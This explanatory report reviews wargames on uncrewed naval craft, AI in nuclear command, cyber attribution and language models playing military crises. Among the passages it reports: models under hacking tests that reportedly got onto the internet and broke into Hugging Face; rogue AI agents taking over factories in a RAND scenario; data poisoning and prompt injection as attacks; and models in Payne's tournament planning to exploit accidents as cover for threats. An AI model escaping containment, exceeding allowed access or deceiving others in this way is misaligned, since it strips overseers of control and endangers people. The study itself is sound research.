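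A declaration also avoids one danger of a signed agreement. CNAS warns that in a crisis, a government may use a violation to justify escalating. A near miss between a Chinese ship and an American drone is easier to overlook if China never promised to keep its distance.

### The half-rung

The players' other main conclusion was that the rules might do little in a full crisis. CNAS suggests that one or both sides might drop the rules because uncrewed craft offer a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. A leader who feels compelled to respond to a provocation but does not want to kill anyone could disable a drone. The other side could accept the loss without having to explain sailors' deaths to the public.

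Shugart connects this to the stability-instability paradox, the theory that rivals may feel safer fighting smaller wars when they are confident that neither will start a nuclear one. Drones might similarly lead to more confrontations, including some "bloodless violence," while making each one easier to end.

This conflicts directly with the rules. Jamming a drone or blinding its sensors is about the mildest attack a navy can make, and the comprehensive package forbids it. Treating drones like crewed warships also raises the political stakes of damaging one, and the half-rung is useful because those stakes are low. Shugart's exemption clause is meant to avoid this problem. But a government that formally suspends the rules during a crisis may appear to be preparing an attack, and the rules would then lapse just when the area is most crowded and an accident most likely.

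Some experimental evidence supports the half-rung. A contributor to War on the Rocks ran nearly identical wargames in which an enemy shot down an aircraft. Some groups learned that it was a drone and others that it had a crew. The groups that lost a drone escalated less. The experiment involved aircraft, not ships, but it allowed a comparison that was impossible in the single games run by RAND and the Atlantic Council.

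The Black Sea collision fits the same pattern. The United States lost an expensive aircraft but did not retaliate with force. A collision in 2001, when a Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 spy plane, was harder to resolve. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China detained its crew. The two governments would have had much less to argue about if the pilot had not died and there had been no crew to detain.

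The experiment and the Black Sea case concern what happens after a drone is lost, so neither shows that drones make a region safer overall. Drones may make attacks more common, as they may have done in RAND's game. Russian pilots have also harassed American drones over Syria, and might have been more careful around crewed aircraft.

The total risk of war depends on how many encounters occur and how dangerous each one is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two navies have ten dangerous encounters a year between crewed ships, each with a 1 percent chance of leading to war. The chance of war in a year is then about 9.6 percent. Now suppose that drones replace the crewed ships and cut the danger of each encounter to 0.2 percent. With 40 encounters a year, the yearly risk falls to 7.7 percent, but with 60 it rises to 11.3 percent. The War on the Rocks experiment provides evidence about the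 danger of each encounter, but not about how many there would be.

The half-rung also works only if the damage is limited to machines. CNAS expects crewed craft to encounter drones at least as often as drones encounter each other, and a drone that rams a destroyer can kill people. A navy may also depend on its drones to find the enemy. CNAS argues that in missile warfare at sea, the side that attacks effectively first usually wins. An admiral whose surveillance drones all disappeared within an hour might therefore take this as preparation for a missile attack and feel pressure to fire first.

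The 2020 fighting on the India–China border suggests that rules can survive a crisis. The rule against firearms mostly held, so soldiers fought with fists and clubs, which created something like an intermediate step in escalation. A rule for drones might do the same if it protected crewed ships absolutely and allowed some nonlethal action against uncrewed ones. Shugart's packages do not make that distinction.

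Both sides now regularly violate the border agreements, and some Indians consider them nearly meaningless. CNAS observes that breaking one part of such an agreement can weaken the rest, as each side loses trust. In the same way, if a government exempted its drones during one crisis, the other side might stop following the rules in the calm period afterward, when CNAS expects them to be most useful.

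Shugart uses the Black Sea collision in *Uncrewed but Confident* to illustrate a gap in the rules, and in the CNAS report as an example of something that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented. The two points are compatible because a rule that covered drones would have let Washington accuse Moscow of a clear violation, but might not have stopped the Russian pilot, who was interfering on purpose. Rules of the road are better suited to a captain who wants to avoid a collision and cannot tell what a drone ahead will do.

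### Since the exercise

Neither government appears to have adopted any of the three packages, although uncrewed vessels have become more capable and more common. In July 2026, China Daily's *Unmanned vessel sets milestone* (2026) reported that a 100-ton Chinese vessel had sailed itself from Zhoushan, near Shanghai, to Sanya on the South China Sea and back, a distance of 4,206 kilometers. *Army demonstrates security capabilities with autonomous maritime systems at Salaknib 26* (Warren, 2026) describes American soldiers operating uncrewed boats with Philippine forces at Casiguran a month earlier. These events make the 2030 scenario look less futuristic than it did in 2023.

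The nearest thing to progress on the nuclear provision is a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should stay in control of nuclear launches. Founders Pledge notes that a similar position entered American law a few weeks later. But a country could honor this position and still put a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed submarine, as long as a person gave the order to fire.

Contact between the two militaries has improved. In 2024, Shugart complained that Beijing often rejected American efforts to restore communication and seemed to treat communication as a reward for good behavior. In November 2026, officers from both countries met in Shanghai for three days under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a regular forum for discussing safety at sea. An unnamed Chinese expert told Global Times that such talks could reduce miscalculation and help the two sides handle unexpected incidents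 (*China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026).

CNAS had recommended negotiating the minimal amendment in the existing maritime talks. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), the official Chinese statement, says the officers reviewed how the two sides had carried out the 2014 memorandum over the past year and exchanged ideas on topics for a 2027 working group. It does not mention uncrewed ships or aircraft.

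## Exercises about false warnings, disputed causes and silence between capitals

A handful of exercises have put players in the position of officials who cannot tell whether a warning is true or who caused an incident's damage. Most were seminars in which a facilitator took one group through a scenario. Rules of the road, which can help a captain who meets an unfamiliar vessel at sea, do much less for officials in this position.

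In two exercises from 2025, one by the Institute for Security and Technology and one by RAND, players did not know what had caused the crisis, so they had nothing definite to tell Beijing. In an earlier exercise by the institute, players doubted the advice of their own machines. At Red Horizon, a Harvard game in 2018, the American team knew that its own computers had gone wrong and kept this from everyone else.

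### Advice that players did not trust

The institute's earlier exercise dealt with AI in nuclear command. The State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the project, and the Institute for Security and Technology published the results in February 2023. The players included AI researchers and specialists in nuclear command. They acted as national security advisers to a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries.

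Each round gave AI a larger role in the nuclear systems. Players first considered whether to add it, then how to respond when a rival matched them and tried to get ahead. Later rounds combined separate data streams, fed them to a program that advised the leader, and introduced attacks on that program. In the last round, the program also helped choose targets.

The players were wary of many of these systems but willing to leave them on during the crisis, partly to find out how well they worked. Some were willing to test a system this way but not to use it. That distinction may be hard to maintain, because advisers can hardly ignore a report of incoming missiles, even from a program on trial.

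An AI expert in the group said that a program's error wastes some time if officials treat its output as an idea to check, but may end the discussion if they use it to confirm what they already suspect. The institute concluded that safety depends on both the algorithm and how people use it.

Players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines. Some argued that officials learn over a career how much to doubt a human report, and can ask the person behind it to explain, but have not learned how much to doubt a program's output. Several others cautioned that people probably overrate human intelligence reports too. The institute did not measure the size of the gap in trust.

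The reasons for the distrust matter more than its size. The AI researchers asked whether the systems in the scenario were realistic. The policymakers couldn't tell which systems were realistic and distrusted any that were hard to understand. This kind of distrust gives little protection, because a reliable program may be harder to understand than an unreliable one.

This finding seems to contradict the experiments on automation bias, in which people followed a faulty aid against their own training, but the settings were very different. The people in those experiments were busy with a task, while the institute's players were in a discussion with AI researchers who kept raising technical doubts. The institute thought the results would probably have been very different without those researchers.

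The finding is also almost four years old. The institute expected the distrust to fade with familiarity, and there are signs that it has. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the general commanding American forces in South Korea told reporters about regularly consulting ChatGPT for help with command decisions. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) traces the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo to an analyst at Special Operations Command. That report also got a long way before anyone stopped it.

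### What a suspicion of tampering does

The players' greatest fear about information was data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data that an AI system learns from or reads. They often asked how they could know it had not already happened. They worried most when leaders depended on a single system that merged many sources, because the leaders would have nothing independent to check it against.

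The institute called the attacker's gain a "liar's dividend", whether the result is paralysis or inadvertent escalation. An attacker may not have to corrupt anything, as long as the other side thinks it might have.

A calculation not in the institute's report shows how the same initial suspicion can produce both results. Suppose officials put the chance of an attack at 10 percent, and their warning system is right 95 percent of the time whether or not an attack is under way. An alarm should then raise their estimate to 68 percent, and an all-clear should lower it to 0.6 percent.

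If they already thought there was a one-in-five chance that an intruder had rigged the system to show an attack, the same alarm would raise their estimate to only 31 percent, and they might wait when they should act. If they instead saw the same chance that the intruder had rigged it to show calm, an all-clear would leave the estimate at 2.7 percent, more than four times what it would be without that suspicion. If the feared attack were nuclear, even that estimate might be enough to keep bombers on alert, which the other side would notice.

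Some players proposed going back to the last data they trusted and asked whether this was technically possible. Even if it is, that data might be days old, and in a crisis the other side's forces would have moved since.

Players also worried that a rival in a hurry might skip the testing that would catch false alarms. A false alarm in the rival's nuclear warning system could endanger their country as much as one in their own system. Helping the rival test its systems would make both countries safer, but sharing too much about test methods could help it build better weapons.

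Some players suggested telling the rival that their side's systems were still experimental. This might calm a rival that feared a fully automated opponent, but the rival could not check the claim, and the same players were keeping the systems on during the crisis. If the rival found that out, it would have less reason to believe the next reassurance.

### A cyberattack with no known author

The Institute for Security and Technology held its second exercise in Washington on April 8, 2025, alongside a symposium on emerging technologies at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players first received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of one of its systems. They then saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and finally faced the possibility that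 China had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at every intellectual task.

Players represented US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments including China's. They argued over how to verify the intelligence, how to contain the system and what response would be proportionate. The institute published these questions but not the teams' answers. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterward that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one. The organizers concluded that current ways of handling a crisis may not suit events this fast and ambiguous.

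The scenario is useful mainly because the early evidence could support either an accident at an American company or an attack by China, and the two would call for opposite messages to Beijing. But without a record of what the teams decided, readers cannot tell from the exercise which way experienced people lean.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in more detail. It reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. RAND paid for the work with its own income and money from donors, including Founders Pledge, which also supported the CNAS workshop on uncrewed craft. Of the 50 players in the four groups, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

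Players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's computers and taking over factories.

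In all four runs, players spent part of the first turn on who was to blame, because the suspects called for responses that ruled one another out:

| If the attacker was | Players thought the United States should |
|---|---|
| China | treat it as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | build a broad coalition, preferably with China in it |
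| A rogue AI agent | work quickly with China to lock down networks |

A wrong guess would therefore waste a week and make the crisis harder to manage. If Washington mobilized around Taiwan in the first turn, it would have to ask Beijing for urgent help in the second, while Chinese forces were responding to the mobilization. The reverse mistake, sharing details of American networks with a government that was attacking them, might be just as bad.

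Players looked for steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be infected, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. These steps give investigators time without accusing anyone. They also leave Beijing unsure what Washington believes.

The players wanted better ways to trace an attack, which requires investigators to establish that an AI agent was involved, find its origin or owner, and then work out whether the owner meant it to attack. A model can attack without its owner meaning it to. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models being tested for hacking ability had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, an online AI community, to complete the test. If a Chinese company's model did the same to an American port, investigators might identify the company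 within days and still not know whether anyone in Beijing had ordered the attack.

By the second turn, all four groups thought cooperation with China was vital, but they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos. They said it would help to have a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI set up in advance. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk. In one run, players pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Even a government that knew the truth and wanted to share it might then have no line it could trust, and Beijing might doubt that the messages really came from that government.

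### Whether doubt makes players cautious

Some evidence suggests that officials who don't know whom to blame will hold back. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, describes CSIS games in which American policymakers faced destructive cyberattacks. Harding and colleagues found that the less certain players were that a government was responsible, the more slowly and tentatively they responded. One player wanted to "hurry up and wait," stalling for time while still doing something forceful. These games were about hacking rather than AI accidents, but the players faced much the same problem.

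RAND's players said that uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive responses and preventive action. Doubt about who was responsible seems to have the opposite effect, and an AI accident would probably create both kinds of doubt. Officials might hesitate for a day or two and then, after a second incident, strike the most likely suspect.

The earlier CSIS game with invented countries loosely fits this pattern. The group that knew less about its rival's AI responded with more force than the other group only after repeated attacks, and the evidence for that difference was weak.

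In very few published Washington exercises do players blame an AI accident on the wrong party. Robot Insurgency comes closest, since players are not told the cause for a whole turn and China is an obvious suspect. But Smith and colleagues report no group that acted against China in the first turn and discovered its mistake in the second. The Chinese team in the Atlantic Council's game blamed the United States for the sunken frigate without proof, but no AI system had malfunctioned.

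More cases may exist in unpublished notes. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of exercises based on nine AGI scenarios over about a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. Many government games are presumably secret.

Game design also contributes to the gap. Organizers who want to study the response to an accident usually tell players that it was an accident, as Hoover did. To study misattribution, they would have to make players commit to a response before revealing the cause, then let a separate team playing the accused country react. RAND's exercise was short enough to repeat many times, but it had only one team, so there was no China team to issue a denial.

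### Members of Congress and a suspected attacker

The CSIS exercise for members of Congress took place on July 21, 2026. Lawmakers from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China played the American side. They included the Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández, according to DiMolfetta. CSIS paid for the event from its general funds, according to its *Opening Remarks* (2026).

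An AI agent named Red Kraken played Beijing. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario begins in summer 2027 with China's largest exercise yet around Taiwan, which in effect quarantines the island. American intelligence then detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that would carry American forces and supplies to the coast.

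Members had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the private companies that run them, and whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. The first decision worked like a board game, with each side spreading a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five were ordinary: ports, ship-tracking systems, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five involved stolen credentials, misinformation, sensor tampering, logistics software, and prompt injection, which means slipping an AI system instructions that it should not follow. A side won a target by having three more tokens on it than its opponent.

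In the first move, members spread their defenses widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, while railways and airports kept running. Members then protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the computer services that connect shippers, terminals and the government. In the third move, it attacked undefended AI tools that forecast demand and schedule cargo, and tried to corrupt the data and approval steps behind them.

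CSIS concluded that China could slow an American mobilization by combining disruption with false data, while keeping its intentions unclear. The last attack resembles the poisoning that worried the institute's players, but it targets freight schedules instead of missile warnings. It would also be easy to mistake for an ordinary fault. If a scheduling program sends ammunition to the wrong port, officials may spend days finding out whether hackers or bad software caused the error. CSIS recommended keeping records of where data comes from, testing ways to return an AI model to an earlier version, and preparing to work by hand.

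The game's rules made part of this outcome likely. Red Kraken chose its targets in response to the members' defenses, so it could look for gaps. If it had 20 tokens, for example, it could win any target defended by 17 or fewer, so members would have needed 18 on each of the ten targets, or 180 in all, to be sure of losing none. The exercise illustrates why a defender cannot protect everything, but a simple program could also have found the undefended targets, so the result is weak evidence that the agent behaved as Beijing would.

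Members learned from their briefing only that intelligence analysts suspected Chinese hackers, which is realistic, since investigators rarely have proof in the first days. In practice, members had little reason to doubt that China was responsible, because the exercise included no other attacker. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) presents the event as a study of what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking.

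Members faced more serious uncertainty about what China wanted. The exercise around Taiwan could have been a show of force, a blockade or the start of an invasion. Some of the cyberattacks did immediate damage, and others seemed meant to preserve access for later. Intrusions of the second kind look much like preparations for an imminent attack, so members could identify the culprit correctly and still misjudge how close they were to war.

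Their decisions about moving American forces are not public. Reporters left the room after the opening remarks so that members and staff could speak candidly, and CSIS's account covers the contest over networks. McCaul said afterward that Taiwan was "ill-prepared for this fight," both militarily and in cyber defense. CSIS urged Congress to fund more games with AI opponents and to test draft laws against them with help from think tanks such as CSIS, which has an obvious interest in that recommendation.

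### An accident that one team kept secret

Players in the Washington exercises lacked information, but at Red Horizon, a 2018 game at Harvard, one team had information that the others would have wanted badly.

*Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard's Davis Center for Russian and Eurasian Studies, describes the incident. Red Horizon assigns up to 70 people from government, the armed forces and industry to teams for the United States, China, Russia and NATO. Each team has confidential objectives, and specialists operate its simulated forces by computer while the teams negotiate.

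During a quiet stretch of the negotiations, the screen that showed American forces crashed. Players wondered whether the cause was a lost internet connection, a cyberattack or a Chinese move. The crash had caused AI software to take over the American side with the goal of winning, and the software had begun preparing a nuclear first strike. When the system came back, the screen showed missile paths to Russia and China. American submarines had surfaced, and a clock was counting down from 50 seconds.

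The players asked how to shut the system down, whether the Russians and Chinese could see what was happening, and how to signal that it was an error. They could not answer the last question in the time available. One participant recalled that a specialist canceled the launches by hand, one system after another, and finished with about five seconds left. The other teams noticed nothing, and the Americans did not tell them until the final debrief.

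The essay suggests that software really failed during the simulated crisis, which would make the players' surprise unusually genuine. But the essay also advertises a later session of the game, so it may exaggerate the drama. It doesn't explain why the American team stayed silent. The team may have decided to hide the incident, or may simply have been relieved that nobody asked about it.

They had good reasons to stay quiet. Negotiations were going on, and by admitting the mistake they would have told Russia and China that American nuclear forces had nearly attacked them. The two countries might have demanded concessions, put their own forces on alert, or refused to believe that it was an accident.

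The American players did not know whether the other side had seen anything, and silence is safe only if it has not. In a real crisis, China might detect submarines surfacing together. If Washington then said nothing, Beijing would have to guess why, and the obvious guess would be that the United States was preparing to attack.

Whether a government should admit an accident depends on how likely its rival is to have noticed and how likely the rival is to believe the explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unexplained scare would do 20 times as much harm as the embarrassment of an admission. If the rival would certainly believe the admission, admitting the accident is better when the chance that the rival has noticed is above 5 percent. If the rival would believe only one admission in four, that threshold rises to 20 percent. Governments that expect disbelief therefore have more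 reason to hide their accidents.

The players in Hoover's games could not hide the incident, because an AI weapon had killed another country's sailors or fishermen. Governments can hide near misses, as the American team did at Harvard. But a government that has always hidden them will have no earlier admissions to cite when it needs a rival to believe that a deadly misfire was an accident.

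## The same crises played by language models

Hoover's 48 teams were too few to detect anything but a large effect, but language models can play the same scenario many more times. League and Dawson (2026) estimate in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people need months to play dozens. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

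Another reason to use models is that some players are hard to recruit. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that generals and White House officials rarely have a day to spare for a think tank's game, and that Chinese or Russian players with government ties are much harder to get. CSIS proposes having models play them instead.

Other researchers study the models themselves, because officials may come to rely on them for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a model could still shape the options those humans are given, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues argue in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes games in which intelligence officers try out AI assistants on simulated work.

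A model that stands in for an official has to behave like one, but when researchers want to know what kind of adviser a model would make, it doesn't have to resemble anyone, and they are looking for its odd habits.

### Hoover's game with early models

Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan scenario to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. For each move, one model wrote a discussion of about 1,000 words among six imaginary players and then stated the team's choices. Ten teams played each of the eight combinations of weapon accuracy, crew training and Chinese posture, for a total of 80 games per configuration of the experiment.

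The players could take 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the oldest model resembled people most. "About as often" is a loose standard, because it means only that the difference was not statistically significant. If half of the 48 human teams chose an action, then by a standard calculation a model could choose it in anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of its 80 games and still count as a match.

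The ways the models differed from people mostly varied from model to model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose more often than the human teams to let the AI weapon select targets while a person decided whether to fire. After the accident, GPT-3.5 favored a military draft and GPT-4o favored special operations. All three models chose to increase arms production more often than people did.

In some games, Lamparth and colleagues also described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, and in others as an aggressive sociopath. Neither description detectably changed any model's choices. This is a serious problem for CSIS's proposal, because an analyst might get the same advice from such a model whether it was asked to play a cautious Chinese admiral or a reckless one.

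The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to argue, which Lamparth and colleagues called a "farcical harmony." The length of the discussion, a technical setting unrelated to Taiwan, affected the results more than the characters in it did. When the model wrote a longer discussion, the team chose more actions and was less likely to hold fire at all costs or refuse to use the AI weapon.

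### Different answers to the same question

A menu of actions can hide how much a model's advice varies, because two very different plans may include the same actions. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) therefore had five models write free-form advice to the president, using a slightly modified version of Hoover's scenario. For each model, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs, then repeated this 20 times.

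Another program scored how much the answers in each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the score, the researchers altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording gave 0.37. They treated scores above 0.25 as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

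All five models were inconsistent by this standard, and some of the recommended plans had almost nothing in common. GPT-4 varied most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least. Hiding the countries' names did not make the models consistent. Their answers became more alike after the accidental killings in the script, perhaps because the accident left fewer sensible options.

Some of this variation is deliberate, because models normally choose their words with some randomness, which users can turn down. But when Shrivastava and colleagues turned the randomness off and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, most models' answers could vary even more than they had with it on. Two officers who described the same standoff in slightly different words might therefore receive different plans and have no reason to suspect it.

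### GPT-4 against a Chinese team

George Mason University's December 2023 version of Hoover's game let China respond, so GPT-4's advice could affect what happened next. Nine people played one National Security Council committee, and GPT-4 played another with the same nine posts. Both committees received the same briefing, and the organizers assumed that the president followed each committee's advice. The Chinese team responded to each committee separately over three turns of about 40 minutes.

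The human committee took a hard line from the first turn, when it authorized limited force to reach the disabled destroyer. GPT-4 instead ordered the fleet to avoid offensive action and keep talking to Chinese commanders. When China then began blocking trade routes, GPT-4 recommended targeted sanctions, help for Taiwan's cyber defenses and more diplomacy.

China seized Kinmen and Matsu only in the game against GPT-4, although neither committee had ordered forces to defend the islands. The human committee had said it would fight for Taiwan's main island, while the Chinese players thought GPT-4 showed too little commitment to Taiwan. The Chinese players probably also knew which committee was a machine, which may have made them bolder.

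GPT-4 did suggest measures that the human players had missed, including evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a response to Chinese propaganda. The players said afterward that they would often have adopted such ideas if an assistant had suggested them. But it also left some of the organizers' questions unanswered, and it mostly kept to its original priorities while the players shifted toward longer-term goals. Jaffer and Jones could not tell whether the prompts, the training or built-in safeguards caused its caution.

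In Hoover's study, GPT-4 came close to the human teams in aggressiveness, so its mildness at George Mason is surprising. Hoover's scoring may partly explain the difference, because it counted gathering intelligence and deterring an attack as aggressive. GPT-4 recommended plenty of both at George Mason. The nine people there may also have been unusually tough.

### Three newer models with nuclear weapons

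Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a tournament of 21 games in which newer models led two invented nuclear superpowers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. The superpowers were more like the Cold War rivals than like the United States and China.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next action. Each then announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. The choices came from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

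At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would destroy cities. Claude used nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer and happened three times.

In more than 300 turns, the models never chose any of the ladder's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. They de-escalated only by reducing their violence. The other side backed off after just a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

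GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances and never beat another model. With one, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games against other models. These percentages come from very few games and are consistent with one appearance in six without a deadline and eight in eight with one. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular storylines, which may explain some of the difference.

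The tournament is relevant to misfiring weapons because it included accidents. On some turns, the program replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and told only that model, so the move looked deliberate to the rival. At least one such accident happened in 86 percent of the games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began when GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the program replaced it with the most extreme one available.

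In several passages that Payne quotes, the models discussed how to benefit from their accidents. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents might convince the rival that it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude wrote that its rival did not know an escalation had been accidental, which might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. An official who followed such advice would give up the chance to explain the accident while the rival might still believe the explanation.

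### Why models escalate

Earlier studies also found that language models escalated, though their results were less extreme than Payne's. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested tended to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Researchers disagree about why the models escalate.

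Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' failure to de-escalate to their training data. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few writers explain how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn from the threats but have little access to the doubts.

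The text GPT-5.2 was trained on does not easily explain why it was so restrained without a deadline, since the other models were presumably trained on much the same text. Payne suspects the cause was a later stage of training, in which companies reward models for answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. This may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate unless defeat otherwise looked certain. Payne could not check this from outside OpenAI.

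League and Dawson suspect that the game itself leads models to escalate. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models still found a way out of the crisis. The models started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

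They ran each version only a few times, so the result is only suggestive. Unlike Payne's game, theirs also assigned no goals and offered no menu, and they do not know which difference mattered. To find out, they propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately. By the same kind of calculation as for Hoover's teams, 300 games would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 16 percentage points, compared with 40 for Hoover's 48 teams.

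Hoover's study offers some evidence that the goals given to a model affect its choices. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without the president's list of priorities, which ranked avoiding escalation last. With the list, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to hold fire until attacked.

But goals cannot be the whole explanation. In one of Payne's scenarios, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Claude and Gemini played the same scenario and reached threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. A goal or a deadline probably pushes most models toward escalation, though some seem to need a much harder push than others.

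### Results from the end of 2026

In December 2026, CSIS and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, launched a much larger test. Benjamin Jensen, who led the CSIS game about Green and Purple, also worked on it. The test has 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. Varying the country and wording turns these into 9,514 prompts, and eight American and Chinese models answered each one five times. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) stresses that the company does not think AI should make nuclear decisions.

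On the escalation questions, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

This is far below Payne's 95 percent, partly because Payne counted whole games, and each game offered many opportunities for nuclear use. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each turn. If each of about 31 choices had an independent 1.9 percent chance of being nuclear use, 45 percent of games would include nuclear use. The goals, deadlines and mounting hostility in Payne's games might account for the rest of the gap.

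The answers were again unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, even though Jensen and colleagues changed only the order of the options between runs. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this might be sound strategy for a weak state, but it might also reflect a stereotype.

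That test included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Few public results exist for the models of late 2026. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test from November in which the enemy is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop the attack is a strike that would kill 1,000 of the enemy's civilians. Claude made the strike in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when it played China against the United States in the same scenario with only the names swapped.

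Fitoussi found the pattern in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a weaker form of it in Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, but did not find it in the larger Opus 5.5. A think tank that used Sonnet 5.5 for both sides of a Taiwan crisis might conclude that China was the more restrained power, when the model was just less likely to choose to kill Americans. Using invented countries avoids this problem but also hides it from anyone who later asks the same model about real ones.

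According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Chinese officials would presumably consult a model in Chinese, so tests in English may be a poor guide to the advice they would get.

### What machine play can test

Models are well suited to testing how much a scenario depends on its wording. Before inviting 48 teams, an organizer could write 20 versions of the briefing that differ only in phrasing and have several models play each one many times. If the models hold fire when the briefing mentions "fishing boats" but shoot when it mentions "militia vessels," the organizer knows to test that wording on people. People might not react to it at all, but testing every phrase on them would be too expensive for any think tank.

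Running more games with a model does not improve the estimate of what officials would do. With 1,000 runs, a researcher can measure the model's rate of choosing to shoot to within about three percentage points, but that rate may still be far from the human one. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak again and again with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Researchers would need some other measurement to detect the bias, and nobody has records of leaders fighting a nuclear war against each other.

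Comparing language models with human players helps only if there are enough human players. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which simulated a crisis over Taiwan, the one human player on the American side opened by sending ships through the Taiwan Strait. Claude and Gemini did the same, while Mistral and Qwen preferred exercises with allies, which the organizers had rated as equally severe. Another person might easily have chosen the exercises.

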